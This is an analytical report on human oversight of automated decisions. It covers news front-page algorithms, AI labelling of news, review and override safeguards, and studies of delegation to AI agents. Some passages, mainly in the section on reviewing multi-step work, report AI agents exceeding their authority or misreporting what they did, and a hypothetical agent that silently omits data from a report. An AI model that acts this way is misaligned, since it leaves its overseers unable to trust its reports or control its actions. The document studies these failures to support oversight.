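The condition on editorial responsibility is meant to supply that reason. A publisher that takes responsibility for a false article risks a defamation claim and damage to its reputation. This works best for errors about identifiable people, who are likely to notice and complain, as Shambaugh did. It works less well for a wrong explanation of car loans, which may cost thousands of readers a little money without their finding out why. And because a company can hold the responsibility, the condition can be met even if no individual has understood the text, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition demands such understanding.

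Publishers have a commercial reason to avoid the label. In the *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, a six-country survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, 62 percent of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by people, 21 percent with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, and 12 percent with news made entirely by AI. The respondents were judging descriptions rather than articles, so they might react less strongly to a small label under a useful story. Still, a publisher who saw these figures would expect to lose readers by adding a label.

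In the same survey, only a third of respondents thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. Readers cannot tell whether a text was properly checked, because under the exemption a text that an editor has carefully verified and one that she has only skimmed both appear without a label. A regulator could ask publishers to record who reviewed each text, how long the review took and what the reviewer changed. These records would make it easy to identify an editor who approved 60 articles in an hour and changed nothing.

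The NY FAIR News Act, a bill introduced in New York in February 2026, would require news organisations to label material that generative AI has substantially composed and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. Publishers could not avoid the label by doing a quick review, but they would also lose one incentive to review carefully, because a thoroughly checked article would carry the same label as a skimmed one.

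## News front pages: editors and recommendation algorithms

A newspaper has to decide where each finished article appears on its front page and how long it stays there. Editors used to do this by moving headlines up and down by hand, but many newspapers now leave most of these decisions to software. Bad placement is harder to notice than a false sentence, because every word of the article may be true and readers who never see it have no reason to complain.

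Editors' control depends largely on who owns the software. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet uses a system that draws on its journalists' judgements. Publishers had no comparable influence over how Microsoft or Apple presented their articles on the companies' own platforms.

### Giving each story a value and a lifetime

Svenska Dagbladet (SvD) belongs to the Scandinavian media group Schibsted. In the spring of 2015, a group of its journalists tried to rate the value of different kinds of news on a scale from 1 to 5. According to Karén, then the editor-in-chief, they gave 3.5 to a 4 percent fall in the stock market, 4.0 to the prime minister proposing more security cameras in central Stockholm, and 2.5 to the opening of a Strindberg play.

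Storybench's *Meet the Swedish newspaper editor who put an algorithm in charge* describes a system in which a journalist gives each finished story a news value and a short, medium or long lifetime. Software turns the two into a score, places the story and keeps the front page up to date. It can also take account of reader behaviour, such as how often people click on a story and how long they stay.

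Suppose, to simplify, that a story's score starts at 20 times its news value and halves every 8 hours if its lifetime is medium, or every 24 hours if it is long. At noon SvD publishes the story about cameras, with a news value of 4 and a medium lifetime, and a review of the play, with a news value of 2.5 and a long lifetime. The camera story starts at 80 points and the review at 50. Shortly after eight in the evening both have about 40, and from then on the review ranks higher, without anyone moving a headline. If the journalist had given the camera story a 5, it would have stayed ahead until midnight.

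The journalist chooses "medium", but whoever maintains the formula decides what it means. If an engineer changes the 8 hours to 4, the review overtakes the camera story after just over three hours, even though the newsroom entered the same values. Karén writes that SvD ran tests and adjustments for two years "without the editorial staff having had a clue about it". He is praising a system that lets journalists ignore technical matters. But a journalist who doesn't know about a change can't work out why her stories are moving down the page, so some of the real authority over the front page passes to the people who adjust the formula.

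Karén told Storybench that putting together a large package of articles, videos and pictures used to take 15 to 20 minutes and took about 20 seconds with the system. He credits the time saved with producing more investigative journalism. SvD lost almost 2 million dollars in the third quarter of 2013, but its financial result for 2016 was the second best in its history. It also cut newsroom staff and outsourced much of its print production, so it is unclear how much the algorithm contributed to the recovery.

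### From a shared page to a personal one

SvD later began to redesign its home page. Its editor, Lisa Irenius, told WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, that it did so because readers wanted other kinds of content as well as news. In *Lisa Irenius from culture editor to leading Svenska Dagbladets digital future* (2025), she said SvD would work much more closely with Schibsted's other newspapers on product development. One of these, Aftenposten in Norway, has published far more than SvD about how its front page works.

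Aftenposten's journalists enter a news value and a lifetime for each story. According to Winsnes in *Front Page Reinvented*, the formula combines these with the time of publication, traffic, how well the story sells subscriptions and its relevance to each reader. To estimate relevance, the software looks for people with similar reading habits. If many readers of two articles go on to read a third, the software may recommend the third to others who have read the first two.

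Editors still place the top stories themselves. Schibsted (2023) describes five or six such positions and says editors can also pin stories further down. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes four, with software selecting up to 90 percent of the remaining articles. The Fix's *How Norway's Aftenposten reinvented its homepage with AI-powered personalization* (2025) mentions three. The number of hand-placed stories may have fallen, or the accounts may describe different versions of the page.

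Aftenposten reports that subscribers' click-through rate on the personalised positions rose by about 25 percent in a year, after rising 4 percent the year before, when those positions were not personalised. The news may have been more interesting in the later year. Stronger evidence comes from controlled tests with non-subscribers, in which a ranking designed to sell subscriptions raised sales by 11 percent at best.

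### An experiment with the fourth story

In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) compared an editor with an algorithm at a large German news site that had more than 20 million visitors a month and earned most of its money from advertising. The experiment ran from December 2017 to May 2018 and covered 154.6 million sessions.

Each time a reader opened the home page, she saw one of two versions, chosen at random. In one, the editor had ordered all of the articles, about 80 in total. In the other, the top three stayed the same, but an algorithm filled the fourth position with the article it predicted she was most likely to click on, choosing only from those the editor had already selected for the page. It based this prediction on her past clicks, if it had any, and on what other readers were clicking on at the time.

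| Comparison | Clicks on the fourth story: algorithm against editor |
|---|---|
| All sessions | −1.1% |
| The same readers with and without the algorithm | about +4% |
| Readers with 50 earlier visits | +18.5% |
| Six days with outdated personal data | −11% |

The paper emphasises the 4 percent gain, which comes from comparing each reader's sessions under the algorithm with the same reader's sessions under the editor. This comparison excludes readers who came only once, because they have no second session to compare. They are also the readers on whom the algorithm had the least data. The editor did better with readers who had visited up to three times, and the algorithm did better from around five visits. Its advantage levelled off after about 50.

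Because every session was assigned at random, the plain comparison better estimates what would have happened if the algorithm had filled the position for everybody. Clicks there would have fallen slightly. The gain of about 4 percent is closer to what the site could expect from regular readers.

The choice affects the paper's revenue estimate. Claussen and colleagues assume that automating the whole page would raise all clicks by 3.75 percent, and calculate extra advertising income of 18,270 dollars a month, compared with 7,200 for a data scientist. If clicks instead fell by 1.1 percent, the same calculation would give a monthly loss of about 5,400 dollars before salary costs. Both revenue estimates also extrapolate to the entire page from one position, which received about 3 percent of the site's clicks.

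The site could get more from both by showing new visitors the editor's choice and regular readers the algorithm's. In the journal version of their paper, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination would bring up to 13 percent more clicks. As with the filter proposed for Zalando's pricing overrides, the firm would decide in advance whose judgement to use in which cases.

### Surprising days and an unnoticed bug

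The editor also had an advantage when the news was unusual. On the roughly one-fifth of days when at least one subject attracted exceptionally high interest, the algorithm's usual gain turned into a small loss. The same happened with sports news when German athletes won gold medals at the Winter Olympics. For political news, the algorithm's lead shrank on days with surprising developments but did not disappear.

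An editor can recognise that a resignation matters before anyone has clicked on the story. The algorithm relied on clicks and updated its estimates of each reader's interests only once a day, so an unexpected event might be over before the recommendations reflected readers' interest in it.

In the first week of January 2018, a programming error cut the algorithm off from new personal data. Someone had written the year 2017 into the code as a fixed value, so after New Year the software kept working with what it had learned in December. Nobody noticed the error for six days. Clicks fell to 11 percent below the editor's level, and the gap grew each day.

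The page would have looked normal to anyone who opened it, because the fourth position still contained a real article by a journalist. Each reader also saw a different choice, so an editor checking her own screen couldn't know what others were getting. The site could measure the damage because a control group of sessions still showed the editor's page. If every session had been personalised, the site might have blamed the fall in clicks on quiet holiday news.

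### What clicks leave out

A click shows that a headline attracted a reader, but not whether the reader learned anything or whether the article was more important than the one it displaced. An editor may place a story about pension reform fourth on the front page because she wants people to know about the reform, even if most will only read the headline. If the algorithm replaces it with a football story that gets more clicks, this counts as an improvement in an experiment that measures clicks.

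Claussen and colleagues defend using clicks as the measure on the grounds that the site relied on advertising and its editors watched traffic closely. Subjects that received more clicks also received more space on the home page. Clicks are therefore a fair measure of commercial success, but editors who care about traffic can still make exceptions for stories they consider important.

The algorithm also narrowed what people read. The researchers measured this by squaring each reader's share of clicks in every broad category, such as politics or sport, and adding up the squares. A reader who clicks on only one category scores 10,000. The average was about 7,500, and the algorithm raised concentration by 6 percent for the fourth position. For someone who reads only two categories, this would be like moving from an 85–15 split to 88–12. The change was small, but it grew as readers returned and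 the algorithm learned more about them.

Personalisation can also help readers whom a common front page serves badly. Schibsted's product managers argue that a newspaper with a single front page will design it for the largest group, which at Norway's biggest media houses is men in their fifties. GXpress' *Filtered content for you… even if you're in a minority* (2025) reports that Aftenposten added recommendations based on similar readers partly to reach audiences it had neglected. According to The Fix, a wider range of topics became visible as a result, especially to readers in their thirties. This doesn't contradict the German result, because the range of topics can grow across the whole readership while shrinking for each person.

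The German algorithm also did better with readers whose tastes were close to the average. A newspaper that wants to serve readers with minority tastes therefore has to check how the software performs for them separately, since good overall results may come mostly from other readers.

### Do editors who set values keep more control?

Swedish Radio, the country's public broadcaster, argues in LSE's *This Swedish radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (2020) that using data "does not mean we give up our editorial control". Its editors rate each of the hundreds of stories it produces every day. Stories rate higher for qualities that clicks would not measure, such as reporting from the scene and including the people affected.

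An editor who arranges a front page by hand controls what it looks like at a given moment, but not what each reader sees over a day. Aftenposten's managers point out that a reader who visits at 11 a.m. may see entirely different stories from one who visits at 3 p.m. If the editor moves an important story down at noon, the afternoon reader may miss it. A system that records what each reader has seen can keep a story with a high news value near the top until that reader has seen it, which no editor could do by hand for thousands of readers.

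Schibsted gives high news values enough weight that a football fan still sees news of the invasion of Ukraine at the top of the page. An editor who sets a story's news value can therefore affect every reader's page with one decision, much as AP's editors could correct thousands of earnings stories by changing a template.

But an editor can't express everything she knows about a page by giving each story a number. She may want to keep a cheerful travel article away from a report on a plane crash, or put two articles together because one answers the other. Both instructions concern how stories relate, rather than the value of a single story. The scale also stops distinguishing between stories if every desk gives its own work a 4 or a 5. Publication time and reader behaviour will then decide most of the ranking, even though journalists are still entering values.

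Gartry's *Personalised news* describes frustration with the algorithm at Swedish Radio, where some digital staff called it a "straitjacket". Some pinned stories to the top or changed their publication times to make them more visible. Pinning is an ordinary override, but changing the time gives the software false information, which makes it harder to see later how often editors disagreed with the ranking. A newsroom that wants to learn from those disagreements should make pinning a story easier than changing its publication time.

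Gartry also describes a Danish project that failed after journalists struggled to build their news values into an algorithm and worried about losing control. Neither case shows which method of editing gives more control, and clicks would be a poor measure of that control.

For most of a long page, the argument for having editors set values instead of placing each story is still stronger, because nobody placed the stories far down the page with much care. The argument is weaker for the top few positions, where context and surprise matter most, and Aftenposten's editors still fill those themselves. It also depends on editors knowing when somebody changes the formula, and SvD's staff did not know.

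### When another company controls the page

Karén told Storybench that a publisher needs to own its technology to decide how, when and where it publishes. Two well-known disputes show what can happen when a publisher does not own its technology.

In 2023 Microsoft's news service carried a Guardian article about a woman's death. Microsoft's software placed a poll beside it that asked readers to guess how she had died. Some readers blamed the Guardian, which had neither written nor approved the poll. The newspaper complained, and Microsoft stopped adding such polls to news articles.

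Apple's software shortened notifications from news apps on iPhones. In December 2024 it put false headlines under the BBC's name, including one claiming that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained about the error, but only Apple could correct it, and Apple did not suspend the summaries for news apps until January 2025.

These cases involve three kinds of control that are easy to confuse:

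| | Setting the system's aims | Correcting one output | Withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftenposten's editors | Partly, through news values and rules | Yes, by pinning a story | The newspaper could return to placing stories by hand |
| The Guardian on Microsoft's pages | No | Only by asking Microsoft | By ending the supply of articles |
| The BBC in Apple's summaries | No | Only by asking Apple | By sending no notifications |

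AI assistants extend the problem from single headlines to whole answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed around 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and serious problems with sources in 31 percent. Broadcasters have an interest in such a result, and the assistants have changed since the answers were collected in mid-2025. Errors about sources matter especially because they can attach a publisher's name to something it never reported.

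Search companies have also begun to rewrite headlines. In December 2025 The Verge reported that Google was testing AI-written headlines in Discover, its feed of recommended articles, in place of the publishers' own. An editor may have worded a headline carefully to avoid overstating the story, and a shorter version can remove that caution.

A publisher can leave such a service, but it loses the readers who come through it. The BBC could have stopped Apple from summarising its notifications by not sending any, but then it could not have alerted those readers to the news.

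## Which tasks lose human control most readily

People can keep control of one part of a job and lose it in another. Aftenposten's editors, for example, place the top few stories themselves and leave most of the page below to software. Comparing tasks therefore makes more sense than comparing occupations. The cases cover seven tasks: setting prices, inspecting parts, controlling an industrial process, answering routine enquiries, stating company policy, writing articles and selecting stories for a front page.

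### Six features of a task

Six features affect how easily people lose control of a task and how much harm follows:

- The number of decisions. Someone can think about each of ten decisions a week, but not about each of a million.
- The time available for each decision. This depends on deadlines as well as staffing, since a customer in a chat won't wait an hour for a second opinion.
- The cost of checking the output. An operator can read a gauge in a second, but an editor may need over an hour to verify an article.
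- How soon an error shows. Until it does, nobody has a reason to step in.
- Whether anyone can undo the error. A shop can pay a refund late, but a carmaker can't take back an accident.
- Who bears the error. A firm finds its own losses in its accounts, but it learns of other people's losses only if they complain.

Even when errors are easy to spot, it can matter who is harmed by them. Some companies search criminal records automatically and send employers reports on job applicants. Adams-Prassl writes in *Regulating AI at Work* that these reports often contain errors, such as another person's record, and get little or no manual review. The applicant could recognise a stranger's conviction at once, but the employer reads the report first. The applicant may lose the job, while the company that made the mistake loses very little.

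The table scores each task from 1 to 3 on each feature. A 3 means the feature makes control hard to keep or its loss hard to repair. The scores are the author's judgement, based mainly on the cases, and someone else could reasonably change many of them by a point. Inspection here means checking that workers have fitted parts correctly, not reviewing a design.

| Task | Number of decisions | Time for each | Cost of checking | When an error shows | Undoing it | Who bears it |
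|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | 3: millions of prices | 3: seconds | 3: needs an experiment | 2: after weeks of sales | 1: change the next price | 1: mostly the firm |
| Inspection | 3: millions of parts | 3: seconds | 1: look at the part | 3: after months or years | 3: recall the car | 2: owners and the firm |
| Process control | 2: hundreds a day | 2: minutes | 1: read a gauge | 1: within minutes | 2: easy, unless there is an accident | 2: the firm and people nearby |
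| Routine enquiries | 3: thousands a day | 3: the customer is waiting | 2: read the chat and the order | 2: when the customer comes back, if she does | 1: reply or pay later | 3: the customer |
| Policy statements | 2: some of these chats | 3: the customer is waiting | 1: compare with the written rule | 2: when the customer relies on it | 2: money is repayable, a trip is not | 3: the customer |
| Article writing | 2: from one a day to dozens | 1: hours | 3: check every claim | 3: when a reader notices | 2: a correction misses early readers | 3: readers |
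| Story selection | 3: a page for each reader | 3: the page loads at once | 3: no agreed right answer | 3: perhaps never | 2: earlier readers have left | 3: readers |

A firm can change some of these scores by doing the task differently. The Associated Press's earnings stories would score 1 for the effort of checking, because an editor can test the template before the software writes any stories.

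### Frequent losses and expensive ones

How often the people in charge miss a wrong decision depends mostly on the number of decisions, the time available for each and the effort of checking them. Pricing and story selection each score the maximum of 9 points on these three features combined, and process control scores the lowest, with 5. The damage from a wrong decision depends more on how soon the error shows, whether anyone can undo it and who bears the harm. On these features, inspection, article writing and story selection each score 8 points, while pricing scores only 4.

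Pricing has the widest gap between the two totals, which helps explain why firms delegate it so freely. If software sets 1,000 discounts wrongly and each mistake costs 3 euros, the firm loses 3,000 euros, sees weak results within weeks and can change the prices. A carmaker that approves one weak clip may fit it to 30,000 cars before the first one breaks. At 150 euros a repair, that decision costs 4.5 million euros. A manager who only counted missed errors, 1,000 in pricing and one in design, might wrongly conclude that pricing was the bigger concern.

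Rare decisions can look safer than they are, because a firm has time to put a person in charge of each one. That person adds little if she knows no more than the software, like a younger engineer who checks a connector against the same written list the software uses. Because the decisions are rare, she also gets few chances to learn, and she may have moved to another job by the time the result is known.

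The table does not show how much harm each error does. Placing a story too far down the page scores high because the harm is hard to notice and repair, although it is very small for any one reader. A newspaper would have to judge separately how much it matters if thousands of readers miss a report on pension reform.

### What firms and workers delegate now

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90 percent of firms used software in at least one of these ways, compared with 76 to 81 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan.

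Firms in most of these countries used software less for decisions with serious consequences. In the four European countries, 69 percent used it to instruct workers, for instance by allocating shifts, but only 35 percent used it to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23 percent used it to reward good performance and 14 percent to punish poor performance. This is what one would expect from the features, since a manager can correct a bad shift more easily than an unfair warning. American firms were the exception, as around 90 percent used each of the three kinds of software.

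A workplace can use such software without delegating decisions to it. The OECD's definition includes tools that only collect data, so an electronic time clock could count. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, finds that most current tools assist managers instead of fully automating their decisions. The figures it cites vary widely with the question asked. One survey found that algorithmic management affects 42.3 percent of workers in the EU, while another estimated that only 14.5 percent of firms use it.

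Among the managers who used the software, 28 percent told the OECD that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 percent said they could not follow its logic. The first problem is a loss of tracing and the second a loss of understanding. Even so, 60 percent thought the software had improved their decisions. They may be right, but people who can't follow a recommendation have little basis for judging whether it was better than what they would have decided themselves.

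Usage records show what people do with AI rather than what they say they do. Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) publishes such records for its AI model Claude. It classes a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input, and as augmented if the user and Claude work on it together. The June 2026 edition does not give the overall share of each. The January edition used one million chats and one million transcripts from companies' own programs, all from November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

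Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that 52 percent of use on Claude's website was collaborative in that edition, down from 57 percent a year earlier. But Anthropic notes that the share had risen since the previous edition, so there was no steady trend towards automation. Companies that connect Claude to their own software delegate much more. Automation made up 77 percent of their use in September 2025, according to Claims Journal (2025).

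These figures cover only one AI company's customers, so they would not include Zalando's pricing software or Ford's cameras. The classification also depends on how a person gave Claude the task, not on what she did with the result. She may check an automated translation line by line, or publish a jointly written report without rereading it.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations how much human involvement they wanted in their own tasks, 844 in all. They chose from five levels, from the AI doing everything to the person doing everything. In 45 percent of the occupations, the most common choice was an equal partnership. The answers date from early 2025, and workers may want to stay involved because they enjoy a task or fear for their jobs. They know their tasks well, but an employer can't tell from a preference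 for partnership where the absence of a person would do the most damage.

### Reviewing work done in many steps

An AI agent carries out many steps by itself, so the person in charge receives only the finished work and has to work out what choices the agent made.

Suppose the manager of the online shop asks an agent why refunds have risen. The agent has to decide which months to compare, whether an exchange counts as a refund, and what to do with orders that have no recorded reason. It leaves those orders out and writes a clear one-page report attributing the rise to the headphones. But most of the excluded orders were parcels that the courier had damaged. The manager can check every sum in the report and find no mistake, because the mistake was excluding those orders and the report doesn't mention that they were excluded.

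If she had worked through the question with the software, she could have objected to the wrong step before later ones built on it. Anthropic found less of this back-and-forth in Claude Code, a tool for handing over longer jobs, than in its chat products. When people produced a blog post or article with Claude, the median chat conversation had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt, although the requests were similar.

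Intervening along the way may also improve the result. In the data from November 2025, Claude's estimated success rate in companies' programs fell to 50 percent for tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. The Decoder reports that Anthropic estimated the rate in chats would fall to 50 percent only at around 19 hours. Anthropic's researchers attribute the difference to users correcting the course of a conversation. But people may also bring different tasks to a chat, and Claude itself assessed the transcripts. Newer models would probably do better on both measures.

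Some long jobs remain easy to check. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that agents work well in software engineering because programs can test the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the output. Long-term planning is even harder to check, because there is no correct plan to compare with and early errors compound over the later steps.

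Anthropic's staff have trouble keeping up with their AI agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour of human work. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and reviewing it would take longer. In 2025, according to Anthropic, most employees reported that they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work.

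Supervising AI agents has become a larger part of the work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and monitoring AI rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, and that agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the 80 percent as a share of delays, which would mean much less waiting. Either way, an employee who wants to keep her agents busy has a reason to answer them quickly.

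The pressure also affects work that only a specialist can check. At Anthropic, contracts processed per legal employee rose to about 3.1 times their earlier level between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. If the lawyers spent as many hours on contracts as before, each contract got about a third as much of their time. That could be harmless if the AI took over the clerical parts, but a bad clause may not show until a dispute years later. Anthropic is an unusual employer because its staff know AI well and it has a commercial interest in showing how much work Claude can do.

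Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Inc. Russia, the problem interviewees mentioned most often, 49 times, was the volume of output that people had to check, and they mentioned the need for expert checks and tests 42 times. In 5 percent of the roughly 300 uses, checking cancelled out the time saved. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* notes that the sample excluded companies that had given up Claude, so the share may be higher among all companies that tried it.

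One of the companies hoped to avoid 90 percent of its planned hiring of case processors. After automation, two minutes per case were supposedly enough, but staff still spent more than ten on some cases. Inc. Russia presents this as an obstacle caused by fear of dismissal. But the extra time may also have been the only real check on the software. To find out, the company would have to know how many errors the staff found in that time.

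People who use agents doubt that they would notice the worst failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts, such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done. They presented failures to 73 experienced users, who considered the more severe ones harder to notice. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who had not. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but people can also only report the failures they noticed. The study measured opinions, and most of the largest Reddit communities in it were about programming, where errors are often easiest to test for.

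### When greater accuracy helps

As the software improves, these losses of control will largely stop mattering for frequent decisions with quick, reversible results. More accurate software makes fewer errors, so it matters less that checking each decision is expensive or that nobody has time to do it. A firm can also confirm the improvement, because it soon has thousands of results to compare.

Greater accuracy doesn't reveal the remaining errors any sooner, and may delay their discovery. Suppose a shop's software wrongly refuses four refunds a day, one in ten of these customers complains, and the shop investigates after 20 complaints. By then, 50 days will have passed and the software will have wrongly refused refunds to 200 customers. If better software makes a tenth as many mistakes, the daily harm falls by 90 percent, but the 20 complaints take 500 days to arrive, and the software still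 wrongly refuses 200 customers before anyone investigates.

Greater accuracy reduces how often customers are wrongly refused, but it does not make the remaining errors easier to undo or shift their consequences from the customer to the firm. Its effect on customers also depends on what the software predicts. A system that more accurately predicts which customers will accept a refusal without complaining could save the shop money and treat those customers worse.

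Firms also have the least evidence of a system's accuracy on the rare decisions where they most need it. If a carmaker's software reviews 50 designs a year and wrongly approves 2 percent of them on average, it will make no mistakes in more than one year out of three, so the carmaker would learn very little from a year without mistakes.

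## Which safeguards keep people in control

A firm that can't rely on its software being right has to arrange for people to catch some of the errors. Six safeguards are available, and each catches different errors:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it costs | How it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | Any single error, before it takes effect | A check for every decision | Reviewers start to accept by habit |
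| Override | Errors that somebody happens to notice | Time, and the harm from bad overrides | People stop using it, or use it out of habit |
| Review of uncertain cases | Errors on cases the software finds difficult | Checks for a chosen share of decisions | The software becomes confident about things it gets wrong |
| Random sampling | Errors of every kind, but only a few of each | Checks for a small share of decisions | Nobody acts on the results |
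| Stop function | A fault that affects many decisions at once | Lost output, and a replacement kept ready | The replacement stops working, or people fear to use the switch |
| Regular practice of the task | Skill loss | Slower work | Managers cancel it when the firm is busy |

The last column is the hardest to manage because a safeguard often looks the same after it has stopped working. For example, a clerk may keep pressing "accept" without reading the cases, or a stop button may remain on the screen even though nobody dares to press it.

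### What a day's review can catch

Suppose a large online shop's software makes 10,000 refund decisions a day and gets 200 of them wrong. A clerk takes 30 seconds to check a decision and, when she is attentive, recognises 80 percent of the wrong ones. Checking all 10,000 takes 83 hours, the daily work of ten or eleven clerks, and catches 160 errors. If the clerks' attention slips and they recognise only 40 percent, the shop still pays for 83 hours but catches 80 errors.

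The shop could instead let the software rank its decisions by confidence and have clerks check only the least certain tenth. If this tenth contains 60 percent of the errors, the clerks catch 96 of them in 8.3 hours. A random 5 percent of all decisions contains only about 10 errors, and the clerks catch 8 of them. Checking this random sample protects very few customers, but it lets the shop estimate how often the software is wrong. The least certain decisions can't be used for this estimate because they are not typical.

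| What the clerks check | Hours | Errors caught on a normal day | If attention falls to 40% | If the software makes 200 more errors, all with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83.3 | 160 | 80 | 320 |
| The least certain tenth | 8.3 | 96 | 48 | 96 |
| A random 5 percent | 4.2 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| The least certain tenth and 500 random others | 12.5 | 100 | 50 | 108 |

If a clerk costs 30 euros an hour, the shop spends about 2.60 euros for each error it catches in the uncertain tenth of decisions. Checking the remaining 9,000 decisions takes another 75 hours and catches 64 more errors, at about 35 euros each. The extra checking is worth the money only if an average error does more than 35 euros of harm, which a wrongly closed account could do but a wrongly refused 30-euro refund may not.

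For decisions with serious effects, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, recommends in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that more than one person review each case independently. Two clerks who each recognise 80 percent of errors would together miss only 4 percent if their misses were independent. In the least certain tenth, a second check would then catch another 19 errors and take 8.3 more hours. The shop would catch more errors by using those hours on the next least certain tenth if that contains more than 24 errors. If both clerks trust the software, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second check will add very little.

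### When the software is wrong and certain

Suppose the shop extends its warranty from two years to three, and nobody updates the software. The software now wrongly refuses another 200 customers a day. It applies a clear but outdated rule, so it assigns high confidence to all of these decisions.

If the number of wrong decisions doubled from one day to the next, clerks who review the least certain tenth would notice nothing unusual, because they would still catch 96 errors. In the random sample, they would catch about 16 errors instead of about 8. On a typical day, chance alone moves this number up or down by about 3, so 16 should make a manager suspicious at once, and a second such day should convince her that errors have increased.

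The two methods work well together because they fail in different ways. If the shop draws its 500 random cases only from the 9,000 that clerks would otherwise ignore, the clerks find 3 or 4 errors on a normal day and about 12 after the warranty changes. Using both methods takes 12.5 hours, less than a sixth of the time needed to check everything.

Even then, the shop can misread the figures. If clerks who check every decision find 160 errors a day in March and 80 in June, the software may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped reading. The EDPS checklist suggests planting artificial errors, where this would harm nobody, and recording how quickly and accurately operators respond. The shop could mix 20 invented cases into each day's review, which would take ten minutes. If the clerks catch 16 of them, their detection rate is about 80 percent, so the random sample in which they found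 8 errors probably contained about 10. If they catch only 8 of the 20 invented cases, the sample probably contained about 20 errors.

The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight, describes two other weaknesses of random sampling. Sampling usually finds an error only after the decision has taken effect, and it can overlook people whom the software treats unusually badly. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 customers write in Finnish, and the software gets a tenth of their cases wrong. A random 5 percent would include about ten of these customers and one error, too few to reveal the problem. An extra sample of 100 Finnish cases would contain about ten errors and take a clerk 50 minutes to check, but someone would first have to suspect that language matters.

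### Whether a right to override makes people delegate more

Firms may let employees override software to make them more willing to use it, as well as to correct its mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether overrides increase this willingness in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They asked 288 people to predict how 20 American school students had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could use a statistical model and knew that it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

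When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32 percent chose to use it. The share was 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent when they could replace half of the forecasts with their own. The groups that could make changes also predicted more accurately, because fewer people in them relied on their own judgement alone.

A second experiment with 816 people tested how much freedom they needed to adjust a model's forecasts before they would use it. When they could not change the forecasts, 47 percent used the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 percent did. People evidently wanted some control but cared little about how much. A firm could therefore win its employees' acceptance with an override too weak to correct a serious mistake. If a forecast is off by 30 percentiles, an adjustment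 of 2 leaves it off by at least 28.

Normann and colleagues found a similar effect in a pricing game with 300 participants. Two sellers competed for 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper seller and would pay no more than 4. The algorithm available to the sellers had learned to keep prices high. It charged 4 as long as both sellers did. If the competitor undercut it, it charged 1 until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4.

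Among participants who had to hand over all pricing for a whole game, 53 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 82 percent of those who could override each price. The share fell in both groups as they played more games, so the right to override did not prevent the decline.

The overrides also disrupted the algorithm's strategy. Participants charged more than 1 in 32 to 43 percent of the rounds in which the algorithm recommended that price. This delayed the return to 4, which required both sellers to charge 1 first. By the last game, the average market price was about 2.2 when participants could override the recommendations and 3.1 in a group with no algorithm.

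Customers would welcome this result, since the algorithm was designed to find the most profitable prices and learned to avoid competition. But a person can spoil a useful plan in the same way, by changing a step that looks wrong by itself but that later steps depend on. To judge a single price, she needs to know how it fits into the software's strategy over several rounds.

### Whether overrides improve the decisions

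In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, did the same task of predicting maths results. They chose between almost identical recommendations from an algorithm and from another person. One group had to accept the recommendations, and the other could adjust them.

The right to adjust the algorithm's predictions raised the share of participants who chose it from 66 to 73 percent. This supports the earlier finding, although the effect is much smaller, perhaps because most people were willing to delegate anyway. But the adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants were also more confident in predictions they could adjust.

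People were no better at correcting the worst recommendations. They changed 64 percent of the recommendations with smaller errors and 60 percent of those that were at least 26 percentiles wrong, and they made smaller changes to the latter. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake".

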